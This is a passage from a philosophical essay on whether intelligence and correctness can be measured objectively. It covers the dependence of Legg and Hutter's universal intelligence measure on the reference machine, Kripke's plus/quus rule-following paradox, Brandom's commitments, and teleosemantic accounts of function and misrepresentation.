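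Suppose the shortest program on machine A is 3 bits long for the matching game and 10 bits for the opposites game, and on machine B the lengths are swapped. A 3-bit program has a weight of 2⁻³, or 0.125, and a 10-bit program has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.001. The table gives each agent's score if these are the only two environments. It also includes a "learner", which tries both buttons and then follows the rule that is rewarded, getting a reward of 0.9 in either game.

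| Agent | Reward in the matching game | Reward in the opposites game | Score on machine A | Score on machine B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matcher | 1 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.001 |
| Contrarian | 0 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.125 |
| Learner | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.113 | 0.113 |

The matcher scores 128 times as much as the contrarian on machine A and 1/128 as much on machine B, although neither agent has changed.

Whether "same" is simpler than "different" can depend on a machine's basic components, so Machine B is less perverse than it may sound. Engineers can build an entire computer from only one type of component, either the NAND gate or the NOR gate. Detecting whether two signals differ takes four NAND gates, and detecting whether they match takes five. With NOR gates, the numbers are reversed.

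A theorem limits how far the choice of machine can move the scores, but it doesn't guarantee that the ranking stays the same. Any universal machine can run another machine's programs if it first receives a translator of fixed length, so switching machines changes program lengths by no more than a constant. In the example, a constant of 7 bits is enough to account for the whole difference. Seven bits hardly matter when comparing programs thousands of bits long, but they can multiply an environment's weight by 128.

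Legg and Hutter acknowledge this but expect the effect to be minor for highly capable agents if the reference machine is simple. The learner's steady score in the table gives some support to that. However, Leike and Hutter later proved that a bad choice of machine can make the measure almost worthless, even for AIXI.

Their argument relies on AIXI needing its own reference machine to judge which environments are likely. Suppose we know the first action AIXI will take. We can describe an environment in which that action leads to no reward forever, while any other first action leads to the maximum reward forever. We can then choose a scoring machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight. On that machine, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and any agent that takes a different first action scores at least 0.999.

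The opposite trick works for any policy that a computer could carry out, including doing nothing. The environment behaves normally until the agent acts, then never gives a reward again. If the machine gives this environment enough weight, doing nothing gets almost the highest possible score. For agents with a fixed lifespan, Leike and Hutter also found machines on which every policy scores exactly the same. They conclude that Legg and Hutter's measure is "entirely subjective".

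Prediction suffers less from this problem. A program that predicts a series of digits receives each digit whether or not it guessed correctly, so a bad initial assumption causes only a limited number of errors. But an agent that never tries an action may never find out what the action would have earned, so it can keep a bad assumption forever.

These proofs rely on machines that Leike and Hutter designed to produce such results and that they themselves call unnatural. The proofs don't show that ordinary agents would be ranked very differently under different ordinary programming languages, and Legg and Hutter found that the order of their own simple agents was not particularly sensitive to natural choices of machine. But nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "natural". Markus Müller tried to derive one from how easily universal machines simulate one another, but the average he needed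 does not exist. We could require the reference machine to have short translators to and from some standard machine, but then we would have to choose the standard machine.

Another option is to require symmetry, so that an agent acting at random scores exactly one half. One way is to give each environment the same weight as its mirror image, in which the rewards are reversed. The matching and opposites games are mirror images, so the matcher and the contrarian would tie and the learner would beat them both. This is an improvement, but it isn't enough, because we could still choose a symmetric machine that favours environments where the best plan is to drop whatever has just earned a reward and repeat whatever has not. An agent that learned the wrong lesson from every reward would do well on that machine.

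Once we fix the machine, each agent's score is a mathematical fact that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. But nothing about the matcher favours machine A over machine B, so the measure is arbitrary in the relevant sense unless there is some other reason to prefer one machine.

### What if every problem counts equally?

Giving every environment the same weight, which might seem fairer, is impossible if there are infinitely many environments, because equal weights would add up to either zero or infinity. Even with a finite number, equal weights would make all agents equally good.

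Suppose a program sees a series of three binary digits one at a time, and has to guess the second and the third. Across the eight possible series, it makes 16 guesses. A program that always guesses a repeat of the last digit is right 8 times, and so is one that always guesses a change. Experience doesn't help either, because exactly half of all the long series that begin with a thousand zeros continue with a one.

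David Wolpert and William Macready proved similar results, known as the no-free-lunch theorems, for programs that search for the best solution to a problem. If all possible problems count equally, any two search methods do equally well on average, as long as neither tries the same solution twice. Some critics took this to show that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorems do not apply to their measure, because it doesn't weight all environments equally. They are right, but the differences between agents' scores then depend on the unequal weights, since with equal weights a rock would score no worse than a chess player.

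We could rank agents without weights by counting one agent as better than another only if it does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent is better than another in this sense if we include all computable environments. For example, a grandmaster and a beginner would make different moves in some positions. There is a computable environment that leads to the first such position, then gives reward forever if the player makes the beginner's move and never if the player makes the grandmaster's. The grandmaster does worse there, and an environment of this kind always exists, so the grandmaster can't do at least as well as the beginner in every environment.

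### Simplicity and the structure of the world

Legg and Hutter justify their weights with Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Their example is a test question that asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people answer 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and it gives 58 for k = 5. We prefer 10 because the rule behind it is simpler.

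This is a good description of how people reason, but as a justification it is partly circular. Legg and Hutter point out that intelligence tests count 10 as the correct answer, and take this to show that using Occam's razor is intelligent. But people wrote those tests, and if their judgement is the reason for the weights, then people are still the yardstick, though less obviously. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the aim of relating intelligence to good decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the formula.

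Another of Legg and Hutter's examples shows how much the principle assumes. A questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and points to each in turn, asking "Yes or no?" You get the note if you answer yes and lose it if you answer no. After twelve rounds, any sensible person would keep answering yes, but the questioner plans to shoot you if you answer yes in the thirteenth round. Legg and Hutter say that yes is still the intelligent answer, and that someone not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might survive by luck. This is plausible, but only because we think that patterns usually continue and that few questioners would shoot anyone.

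For some puzzles, we can tell which explanation is simplest without choosing a particular machine to measure simplicity. José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test consists of puzzles such as "a, d, g, j", where the next letter is m. He selected puzzles in which one explanation is much simpler than any other. If the simplest explanation takes 9 bits and the next simplest takes 30, a machine that changes each length by at most 7 bits can't reverse their order. This works well for test questions, but it doesn't tell us how much weight to give each kind of question. Legg and Hutter also criticise the C-Test for measuring how well somebody answers fixed questions rather than how well an agent acts.

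A stronger reply is that the actual world narrows the choice, because we could weight environments by how often they occur. We know of no place where pressing the wrong button first prevents anything good from ever happening again and pressing any other brings endless happiness, so we could ignore most of the environments that cause trouble for AIXI. What the world is like also doesn't depend on what anybody finds simple.

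But it isn't clear how to count environments. If we count by volume, nearly all of them are empty space. If we count by the number of organisms living in them, most are the surroundings of microbes, and the highest scores might go to an agent that is very good at finding sugar. Legg and Hutter make a similar point about animal tests, saying that bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth if the measure were survival or number of offspring. We could instead weight the situations each agent is likely to meet. That seems reasonable for a single agent, but the honeybee and the chess program would have different weights, so their scores would not be on the same scale.

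### Intelligence as a property of an agent in its context

Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, think that we should stop looking for a common scale. They define intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks successfully, and they argue that this disposition belongs to an agent together with its context, which may include an environment, other agents, tools and a language. They compare this to a battery, a wire and a socket, which can light a bulb only when they are connected, so the disposition to light it belongs to the whole circuit. They conclude that intelligence is specific to contexts and tasks, and that different agents' intelligence is "incommensurable", meaning that it has no common measure.

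This view easily handles some cases that are difficult for a universal score. Barack and Jaegle say that a rock isn't an extremely bad tennis player, since it has no potential to play tennis, and we can reach that verdict without weighting every possible environment. The view also explains why changing the persona made such a difference to GPT-4.5, if we count the instructions as part of its context.

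We may still be able to compare agents. A battery can't light a bulb without a circuit, but we can compare batteries by their voltage, which helps us predict what they will do in many circuits. Agents may have similar properties. According to Legg and Hutter, psychologists widely accept that the standard intelligence tests measure roughly the same thing, although their tasks differ. If so, changing the weights of the tasks somewhat wouldn't greatly change how most people rank. So "incommensurable" seems too strong when applied to people.

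The view that intelligence has no single scale is more plausible for agents that are very different from one another. Deep Blue played chess at the level of a world champion, but it couldn't have learned the simplest card game. A person with that talent for chess could have learned one in a few minutes. Human abilities tend to go together, but we can't assume that the abilities of bees or computer programs do. Intelligence density, the measure that leaves out correctness, does put all systems on one scale, but it ranks copying above multiplication.

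Limiting the range of problems can also make a comparison straightforward. However we weight the individual problems, the long-multiplication program beats the copying program on multiplication problems and loses to it on copying problems. The scores don't determine which range we should use. For these two programs, the programmer can tell us, because she wrote one to multiply and the other to copy.

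## Does correctness exist only within a community?

A programmer can tell us whether she wrote a program to multiply or to copy. Nobody designed the programmer, so when she does a sum herself, something else must make addition the standard for her answer. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the philosopher Saul Kripke argued that nothing about a person taken alone could set that standard. He drew the argument from Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work, although many scholars doubt that Wittgenstein would have accepted it. Kripke concluded that we can call a person's answers right or wrong only if we consider that person as a member of a community.

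### Plus and quus

Suppose that you have only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Somebody asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic says that you should have answered 5, because by "plus" you have always meant "quus", which Kripke defined like this:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Even if you had correctly done all 3,249 sums in which both numbers are below 57, counting zero, your answers would fit quus as well as plus. They would also fit infinitely many other functions that differ from addition only for larger numbers.

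The sceptic accepts that 68 and 57 add up to 125. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains, he also grants that your memory is perfect and that you haven't miscalculated. He asks what fact about you made "plus" your word for addition and not for quus. The same fact must explain why you ought to say 125 now, if you want to keep using the word as you did before.

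The sceptic can also challenge the reply that you learned a method rather than a list of answers. Suppose your method for adding two numbers is to count out two heaps of marbles, push them together and count the result. You have also counted only a limited number of heaps, so perhaps you were "quounting", which is the same as counting except that the answer is 5 for any heap made by joining two heaps, one of which had 57 or more marbles. If you cite a further rule to explain what you meant by "count", the sceptic can reinterpret that rule too.

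Simplicity may help us guess which rule somebody is following, but it can't be what makes it the rule. A preference for short programs would select addition over quus, because addition is simpler, but people sometimes follow the more complicated rule. A car park might charge £2 an hour up to a maximum of £20 a day. If an attendant has dealt only with short stays, his records fit the simpler rule "£2 an hour" just as well, but the car park's rule still includes the maximum.

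A designer doesn't solve the problem either. Kripke considered a machine built to add. Any real machine can handle only so many digits, and its parts wear out. We call some of its outputs malfunctions because its designer intended it to compute something else. But the designer has done only a limited number of sums, so the sceptic can ask whether she intended the machine to add or to "quadd".

### Why not go by what people would say?

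According to dispositionalism, you meant addition because you were disposed to give sums. You had never worked out 68 + 57, but you would have said 125 if asked, just as a glass that nobody has dropped would shatter if it fell. Kripke made three objections to this view.

One objection to dispositionalism is that dispositions are finite. Some numbers are too long for anybody to read in a lifetime, so every answer you would ever give also fits a function that agrees with addition for shorter numbers and gives 5 for the rest. A dispositionalist can appeal to what you would say with a longer life and a bigger brain. Kripke replied that nobody knows what such a person would say, and that she might go insane. But scientists often describe dispositions in terms of ideal conditions. Ginsborg (2011), in *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism about Rules*, gives the example of salt, which has a disposition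 to dissolve in water even though it won't dissolve in saturated water. So this objection doesn't seem decisive.

Mistakes are harder to deal with. A schoolboy who always forgets to carry will say that 68 + 57 is 115. If by "plus" he means whatever function he is disposed to compute, he has never made a mistake, because 115 is correct for that function. Joan's fox raised the same problem for the theory that a thought stands for whatever causes it. We could ignore the answers the boy gives when tired or badly taught, but if we exclude those conditions because they lead to wrong sums, we have already assumed that he means addition.

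Kripke's main objection to explaining meaning in terms of dispositions was that a disposition concerns what you will say, whereas meaning something by a word concerns what you should say. Knowing what you would say under ideal conditions still doesn't establish what you should say. Salt is disposed to dissolve in water, but as Ginsborg points out, nobody thinks that a lump that stays solid in saturated water has failed to do what it ought to do.

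Meaning addition by "plus" might instead be a basic mental state, one we can't explain in terms of anything else. Kripke called this suggestion "desperate", because it is mysterious how a state of a finite mind could cover infinitely many sums. Crispin Wright found it less mysterious. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the example of a landowner who intends to prosecute anyone who trespasses on his land. His intention covers trespassers he has never thought of, and that isn't strange. If Wright is correct, Kripke hasn't shown that there is no fact about what a person means. But taking the state as basic doesn't explain how a standard of correctness could arise, which is the question here.

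### Crusoe and the grocer

In his own solution, Kripke accepts that no fact about you makes "plus" mean addition. He asks instead when people are entitled to say that somebody means addition, and what they gain by saying it. His example, borrowed from Wittgenstein, is a customer who hands a grocer a slip marked "five red apples". The grocer recites the numbers up to five and hands over an apple at each one. This works because people agree often enough about how to use "five", "red" and "apple". If a customer started giving bizarre answers to simple sums, the grocer would stop treating him as meaning addition by "plus".

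A Robinson Crusoe who had lived alone since birth couldn't take part in such a practice. He might call leaves "green" for years, and then call a blue shell "green" with equal confidence. Nobody could object, and he would think he was right each time. Wittgenstein wrote of such a case that "whatever is going to seem right to me is right", which he took to mean that the word "right" has no use there. In a community, other people can tell Crusoe that the shell isn't green, so his use of the word can seem right to him and still be wrong.

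Kripke was describing when people may say that somebody has made a mistake. He did not claim that their agreement makes a sum true. He also allowed that we could describe Crusoe as following rules, but thought we would then be applying our own community's tests to him.

### Claims as commitments

The American philosopher Robert Brandom holds that making a claim means taking on a commitment, and that other members of the community keep track of what each speaker is committed and entitled to say. Kublikowski (2025), in *What Is Distinctive About Human Intelligence in the Context of Artificial Intelligence?*, compares this to joining a library. A new reader signs a form that commits her to the rules, and the librarian gives her a card that entitles her to use the books. Similarly, somebody who says that Rex is a dog commits herself to his being a mammal, and can't also claim that he is a fox.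 Rainey notes that, for Brandom, the correctness of such moves is rooted in the speakers' attitudes.

A parrot that says "red" whenever it sees something red isn't playing this game, because it doesn't treat "red" as a reason to say "coloured" or a reason not to say "green".

A language model can easily produce those further sentences, so if it fails the test, it fails for a different reason than the parrot. Suppose a program tells a tourist that a museum is open on Monday and that she can see an exhibition there that day. She shows it a notice that says the museum closes on Mondays. To count as a player, the program would have to defend its claim or withdraw it. If it withdrew the claim, it would also have to give up what it had said about the exhibition, and it couldn't go back to the original claim a minute later without a new reason. It would need to keep track of the tourist's commitments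 as well as its own. In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad uses this standard to ask whether a model that explains itself is giving reasons or only producing text that looks like them.

Other people would also have to hold the program to what it said, but at present they often hold somebody else to it. If an airline's chatbot promises a refund, the customer will demand the money from the airline. Drawing on Brandom, Sparrow et al. (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that making an assertion is an action, and that only a moral agent can give and evaluate reasons. This is a demanding requirement, and being answerable for a claim may take less than being answerable for a crime. A four-year-old can say that there is no milk left and take it back when somebody finds a carton, long before we treat her as fully responsible for what she does.

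Kublikowski uses Brandom to distinguish human intelligence from artificial intelligence. He argues that human understanding involves commitments and entitlements, whereas programs such as ChatGPT work by calculating which words are likely to come next. He considers the obvious objection that a chess program also has commitments and entitlements, because it has to make legal moves and may move when its turn comes. He replies that the program isn't conscious.

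This reply changes the subject from commitments to consciousness. If consciousness is what matters, the theory of commitments and entitlements doesn't distinguish people from programs, because a program could meet every other condition and still fail for lack of consciousness. Kublikowski would need a separate argument that only conscious beings can take on commitments. There may be such an argument, but the claim doesn't follow from the idea that commitments depend on how people keep score.

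### Following a rule or just doing what it requires

An employee who leaves an office building because the alarm sounds for a fire drill is following the rules. A visitor who happens to wander out just as the drill begins does what the rules require without following them. Critics influenced by Wittgenstein often think that computers are always like the visitor. For instance, Sambrotta (2026) argues in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"* that current language models only conform to regularities that look like rules.

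The philosopher Stuart Shanker argued that Alan Turing had described people following very simple rules but hadn't shown that a mechanism could follow any. Turing's account of computation started from a human clerk doing calculations and divided the clerk's work into steps so simple that a machine could carry them out. Wittgenstein remarked that Turing's machines "are humans who calculate". On Shanker's view, however small the steps are, each one is either an instruction that somebody can get wrong or just an event that causes the next event, in which case nobody is following a rule.

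Shanker is right that smaller steps don't explain how there could be a mistake. But the same reasoning would show that people don't follow rules either, since a nerve cell doesn't consult an instruction before it fires. If people can still follow rules, we can't exclude machines just because their circuits only pass on voltages. We have to consider whether the whole system notices and corrects its own lapses, as Ryle required.

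*Robots and Rule-following* (2004) finds a different requirement in Wittgenstein, crediting him as the first to argue that no machine could be intelligent without the appropriate history. Perhaps the employee is following the rule partly because she has been through other drills. If history is what matters, a machine with the right history might be intelligent, whatever it is made of.

Researchers can sometimes test whether a correct answer came from a particular rule. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge to Meaning*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) gave language models an explicit procedure for adding two numbers digit by digit and asked them to write out every step. Qwen3-32B, released in 2025, got 90 out of 100 sums right when the numbers had five digits, but only 24 of those 90 answers came with a correct record of the steps. With 35-digit numbers,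 it got 39 sums right.

The written steps suggest that the model reached most of its correct answers to the short problems without using the procedure it was supposed to use. It may have followed another method, and written steps are an imperfect guide to what happens inside a model. The errors on long sums are weaker evidence, because people also make slips when they add 35-digit numbers by hand. Newer models may do much better, but that wouldn't satisfy the sceptic, because a perfect record on 35-digit numbers also fits a function that differs from addition at 36 digits.

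Barman and colleagues see a further difference between people and models. People hold each other to a rule through ongoing correction, whereas a test compares a model's answers with a fixed list of past judgements. This describes tests well, but it doesn't show that models must remain outside the practice of correction, since users also correct them in conversation.

### When everyone agrees on the wrong answer

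In 1873 the mathematician William Shanks published 707 decimal places of π, calculated by hand. He went wrong at the 528th place, and nobody noticed for about seventy years. If agreement were enough for correctness, Shanks's digits would have been correct until the 1940s.

A defender of the communal view can reply that mathematicians shared methods for calculating π as well as a belief about its digits, and someone found the error by calculating them again. So a community can be wrong by the standard of its own methods even when all its members agree.

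This is a good reply, but the sceptic can still ask what those methods required at the 528th place before anybody had checked it. Simon Blackburn pointed out that a community's dispositions are finite too, so everything its members would ever say fits both addition and some function like quus. And if Crusoe can't distinguish being right from seeming right to himself, a community can't distinguish it from seeming right to everyone in it. Blackburn's argument suggests that the community is in the same predicament as the lone speaker, although Wright (1984) observes that on Kripke's interpretation it is not.

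Crusoe also has ways of checking himself. He might cut a notch in a post every morning and learn from the notches that the highest tides come about every fifteen days. If one of them arrives a day early by his count, he may remember that he cut no notch one morning when he had a fever. Without anyone else's help, he has found a reason to think his count was wrong, though it had seemed right to him. Blackburn argued that Crusoe could form a practice by interacting with his past self and the signs he used. Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker, and separately Colin McGinn, also argued that a practice requires many occasions of use, but not many people.

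The sceptic could suggest that Crusoe's rule never included days of fever, but he could say the same of a whole village that stayed in bed. Other people are useful to Crusoe mainly because they are unlikely to share all his mistakes, which makes his mistakes easier to find. It doesn't follow that there would be no mistakes without them.

The communal view also has trouble explaining where the community's standard comes from. Agreement is a fact about what people tend to say, so Kripke's main objection to dispositions seems to apply to agreement too. Warren Goldfarb similarly complained that Kripke's conditions for calling somebody right only describe what people do. Paul Horwich tried to derive what members of a community ought to say by combining facts about how they use a word with general principles, such as that one ought to believe the truth. But such a principle is already a standard,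 and we would need to know where it came from.

John McDowell thinks this demand for an explanation is a mistake. On his reading, Wittgenstein was attacking the idea that we must interpret a rule before we can follow it. Someone who has learned to follow signposts just follows them, and so takes part in a custom that already includes right and wrong ways of acting. This stops the regress of interpretations. But McDowell's account starts from customs that contain standards, so it doesn't explain how those standards arose.

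Correctness may also come from something other than agreement. *Games and Workshops* (2010) rejects Brandom's comparison of language to a game, and argues that the norms for using words are more like those for using tools in a workshop. Chess players could make a new move legal by agreeing to allow it, but carpenters can't make a loose joint hold by agreeing that it is tight. The standard still depends partly on the carpenters, because they chose to make a chair, but whether they have met it doesn't depend on what they agree.

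### Solitary animals and children

An octopus usually lives alone. One trying to get a crab out of a jar may pull at the lid, fail and then try twisting it. If it had stopped after pulling, it would have gone without the crab whether or not anybody was watching. That makes it hard to believe the strict communal view, on which the first attempt was a failure only by the standards of people who might describe it.

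The argument would be more plausible if it were limited to words and other shared signs. The sound "green" is connected with green things only by how people use it, so it isn't surprising that its correct use should depend on other speakers. Whether an octopus gets at a crab doesn't depend on them in this way. We would still need to know why the octopus's standard is getting the crab and not, for example, turning the lid. The philosopher Ruth Millikan has replied to Kripke that biology can answer such questions. *Brandom and the brutes* also argues that Brandom had no good reason to deny that creatures without language can think about things.

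Children are a problem for the communal view because they have to learn the practice before they can belong to it. If a child needs to understand a rule before she can tell whether she is following it correctly, she can't come to understand it by practising. But if she only acquires a habit, like the parrot's, it isn't clear why the habit should ever lead her to understand the rule.

Ginsborg proposes something between the two. She imagines a child who has learned to count by twos by copying others, but who can't yet say what 40 plus 2 is. After 40, the child says 42. If somebody suggests that she should have said 43, she is surprised and insists that 42 comes next. Another child might put a green spoon in a box with other green things and feel that it belongs there, although she doesn't yet have the concept of green. Ginsborg calls this sense of what fits "primitive normativity", because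 it doesn't depend on recognising a rule.

The child and the parrot may go on in the same way for the same reasons. Training gives each of them some examples, and their natural tendencies lead them to treat new cases as people usually do. Ginsborg thinks the child differs from the parrot in taking her answer, 42, to be the appropriate one, although her sense that it is appropriate doesn't cause her to say it.

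Ginsborg uses this idea to repair dispositionalism. You mean addition by "plus" if you are disposed to give the sum and, in giving it, to regard it as appropriate in light of your earlier answers. Suppose you forget to carry and say 115. You haven't given the answer you were disposed to regard as appropriate, so we can call 115 a mistake without mentioning anybody else.

This works well for slips, but less well for the schoolboy who always forgets to carry, since he regards 115 as appropriate. To say that he means addition, we again have to rely on what he would do under better conditions. Another problem is the child who says 43 after 40 and feels just as sure as the child who says 42. Ginsborg replies that the two children's answers don't have equal standing, because we can see that 42 is appropriate and 43 isn't. She admits that no neutral principle would settle the matter. A sceptic will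 point out that "we" are the people who share the first child's tendencies, so the standard again depends on a community.

Philosophers also disagree about how much the child has to understand. In *Bootstrapping conceptual normativity* (2015), Thornton rejects a version of Ginsborg's view in which the child has no conception of what makes her answer fit, and distinguishes it from one in which she has a "local" conception. *Naïve normativity* extends Ginsborg's idea to social minds in general, and suggests that they may be able to reason without language about how others should act. If so, some sense of correctness comes before the practice of giving reasons, and may help explain how anybody could join it.

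### Practices that nobody designed

If Kripke's argument works, a standard of correctness requires a practice in which people respond to one another's answers, but it doesn't require a designer. People could have developed counting for trading and keeping track of animals, without anyone planning the whole practice or having all of addition in mind.

Some practices have designers, such as the French scientists who drew up the metric system in the 1790s. But on the communal view, a shopkeeper's scales are wrong today because of how people now weigh things, and they would still be wrong if everyone forgot who invented the kilogram.

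A designer would not be enough either. An inventor who had always lived alone on an island might try to build an adding machine, but the sceptic could ask what he meant by "adding". The sceptic could ask the same about a solitary god, unless a god's intentions were exempt from the argument. On Kripke's view, then, the standard for "plus" depends on a community that continues to use the word, not on the purposes of any one speaker or maker.

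## Can natural selection set a standard that nobody chose?

An octopus that turns the lid of a jar without getting the crab has failed, and the communal view can't easily explain why. Biology might explain it better. Doctors call a heart defective without asking what its owner wants or what the community thinks. The most widely held explanation is that a part's function depends on why parts of that kind exist. If so, natural selection can set a standard that no designer or community chose.

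### Why the part is there

In 1973 Larry Wright proposed that the function of X is Z if two conditions hold:

- X is there because it does Z.
- Z is a consequence of X's being there.

Hearts are there because they pump blood, and blood circulates because hearts are there. Wright's analysis also covers tools, since a corkscrew is in the drawer because it removes corks. The analysis excludes lucky uses. Rubner (2022), in *Normal-proper functions in the philosophy of mind*, gives the examples of a corkscrew that props a door open and a heart whose odd thumping helps a doctor diagnose a disease. Both effects are useful, but neither explains why there are corkscrews or hearts. Godfrey-Smith observed in *Functions* (1993) that much of the later work on functions has refined Wright's idea.

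It needed refining because some things meet both conditions without having a function. In a case from the philosopher Christopher Boorse, a scientist notices that a hose is leaking chlorine, but the gas knocks him out before he can mend it. The leak continues because it knocked him out, and he is unconscious because of the leak, but knocking him out is not the leak's function.

Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander avoided such cases by specifying which kind of "because" matters. In Neander's version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes in its entry on mental content, a part's function is whatever earlier parts of the same type did that helped the organism's ancestors pass on their genes, and so caused natural selection to favour the genes for that part. The leak has no such history, because no earlier leaks knocked people out and left copies of themselves as a result.

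### What the heart's history settles

Suppose some early vertebrates had hearts that pumped slightly more blood than others. Their tissues got more oxygen, so they left more young, which inherited the better hearts. Thumping spread along with pumping, but only because the same hearts did both. An animal whose heart pumped silently would have left just as many young, while one whose heart thumped without pumping would have died. So pumping, unlike thumping, helps explain why hearts exist today.

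A heart that can't pump has the same ancestry as one that can, so it has the same function. Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* notes that a part that developed under abnormal conditions may lack the normal structure and be unable to perform its function. A part can also have a function that most parts of its kind never perform. Nearly all sperm die without fertilising an egg, but fertilisation is still their function, because the few that managed it are the reason sperm exist.

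The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) reports an objection from Paul Davies. If a heart is by definition something with the function of pumping, and only things that can pump belong to that type, then a thing that can't pump isn't a heart at all, so it can't be a defective one. Ema Sullivan-Bissett replies that we should classify parts by structure as well as function. This seems right, since a surgeon can recognise a heart that has stopped.

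William Harvey described the heart's function in 1616, long before Darwin, so he can't have meant "the effect that natural selection favoured". Millikan replies that she was defining a theoretical term for modern biology, not analysing what people have always meant. Post, in *From Is to Ought*, defends this approach by comparing it with physics. Physicists identified the temperature of a cup of coffee with the average kinetic energy of its molecules, although nobody could have worked that out from the meaning of "hot".

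### How a healthy frog can be wrong

A frog will snap at a pellet if somebody throws one past it. Nothing in the frog is broken, and the pellet really did cause the signal in its brain, so it isn't obvious what the mistake is. The group of theories called teleosemantics explains what such a signal stands for by its function. Some of them look mainly at what the animal does with the signal and not at what caused it. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, gives the explanation a general form:

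- A state R leads some system in the animal to do B.
- The function of that system is to achieve an end, E.
- R represents C, the condition under which doing B will achieve E.

In the frog, R is the signal from the eye, B is the snap of the tongue and E is catching an insect. The snap will achieve E only if an insect is there, so the signal represents C, the presence of an insect. When the frog snaps at a pellet, R occurs without C, and the signal is false. On Papineau's theory, a pellet can cause the signal without becoming part of its content, so the problem of Joan's fox doesn't arise.

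Mistakes can even outnumber successes. Vervet monkeys have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, and they look up when they hear the eagle call. Papineau imagines that clouds and aeroplanes usually trigger this call. Selection might well favour easily alarmed monkeys, because a false alarm wastes only a glance, while missing an eagle can be fatal. But the call helped monkeys only when there was an eagle, so it means "eagle".

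Some beliefs might be useful because they are false. Suppose most people overrate their own popularity, and this keeps them enterprising. Papineau replies that one belief can have two functions, just as large earlobes might help an animal both to hear and to keep cool. The belief encourages its owner, but it is also supposed to guide her actions, and it does that badly if she pays to enter a popularity contest. His reply assumes that guiding action is the function that determines truth. This is reasonable because people use beliefs about almost anything to guide action, but only a few to keep their spirits up.

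### The hoverfly's rule

Kripke's sceptic asked what fact about you makes "plus" mean addition and not quus. Millikan (1990), in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, accepted that anyone who explains thought in natural terms must answer him, and she began her answer with the male hoverfly. When he sees a female pass, he darts off to intercept her, and how he turns depends on how her image moves across his eye. His ancestors caught females because their turns conformed to this rule, though nobody taught it to him and nothing in him states it.

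Millikan calls this the proximal rule, because it concerns only what happens at the fly's eye. The distal rule is to catch the female. A male can conform to the proximal rule and still miss, for example because a gust of wind carries the female off course. He has then done one of the things he is supposed to do and failed at the other.

The sceptic can invent a "quoverfly" rule, which is the same as the proximal rule except that the fly should destroy himself if the image moves at a speed within a narrow range that no hoverfly has ever met. This rule fits every successful past chase. Millikan replies that conforming to the quoverfly rule is not why the fly's ancestors caught females, so it isn't one of the fly's biological purposes.

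The ancestors' turns fitted both rules equally well, but she can choose between the rules without assuming what she needed to prove. An explanation can fit all the facts and still include a part that explains nothing. The ancestors succeeded because turns of a certain size brought them closer to a moving target, and the clause about self-destruction adds nothing to that explanation. She is relying on more than a preference for simple rules. The car park's £20 maximum was a real part of its rule even when nobody had stayed long enough to pay it, because somebody had decided on it and put it on the sign, whereas nothing comparable happened in the history of hoverflies.

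Millikan's account also distinguishes what the fly should do from what he would do, which dispositionalism could not. If a flaw in his nerves would make him fly in circles at some speed he has never encountered, he is disposed to circle, but circling would still be a mistake.

Addition is harder to explain this way, since no ancestor's survival depended on 68 + 57. Millikan argues that individuals can acquire different purposes from their experiences. A rat that has had a bad experience with soap may acquire the purpose of avoiding soap, even if no other rat ever had that purpose. A person could similarly acquire the purpose of adding through a general ability to learn, though Millikan says much less about how this works for arithmetic than about flies. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, Kripke and Millikan both hold that something external makes you mean plus. Kripke thinks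 it is a community, while Millikan thinks it is a history. Her answer has the advantage of also applying to Crusoe, who has a history but no community.

### Flies, food or dark specks?

Jerry Fodor asked us to suppose that, where frogs live, all flies are small, dark, moving specks and all such specks are flies. Every frog that benefited from snapping at a fly was also snapping at a speck. We could therefore call the frog's detector a fly detector or a speck detector, much as we could call the drinks machine a detector of quarters or of balboas. Unlike the frog, the machine had an owner we could ask which coin it was meant to detect.

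Even without Fodor's assumption, selection usually favours a whole chain of effects. Neander imagined antelopes with a new form of haemoglobin that absorbed more oxygen. The extra oxygen let them climb to higher ground, where richer pasture made them healthier, and so they had more young. Every step helped the new haemoglobin spread, so every step seems to be part of its function.

The table applies four proposals to three things that a frog might snap at. It includes the hand because frogs with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, do snap at experimenters' hands.

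| Proposal | What the signal represents | A pellet | A dark scrap of meat on a moving thread | An experimenter's hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Millikan | frog food | mistake | correct | mistake |
| Papineau | a flying insect | mistake | mistake | mistake |
| Neander | something small, dark and moving | correct | correct | mistake |
| Nicholas Agar | small, dark, moving food | mistake | correct | mistake |

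Neander gives this answer because a frog's eyes don't respond to nutrition. Selection could only have favoured a sensitivity that ancestral frogs had, and they were sensitive to size, darkness and movement. Her theory also fits how scientists usually explain vision, which is by starting from the visible features of objects. Millikan thinks that what a state represents can differ from what causes it. Otherwise, she asks, how could a tortoise think there is food in some direction, given that nobody can see whether a thing is nutritious?

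Papineau tries to stop the chain by looking for the effect specific to each part. If a body gets too little oxygen, the lungs may be at fault, but if the blood isn't moving, the heart has failed. Pumping is therefore the heart's specific function, although its functions also include circulating oxygen and keeping the animal alive. Similarly, the system that controls the frog's tongue has done its job once the frog catches an insect, even if the stomach fails to digest it.

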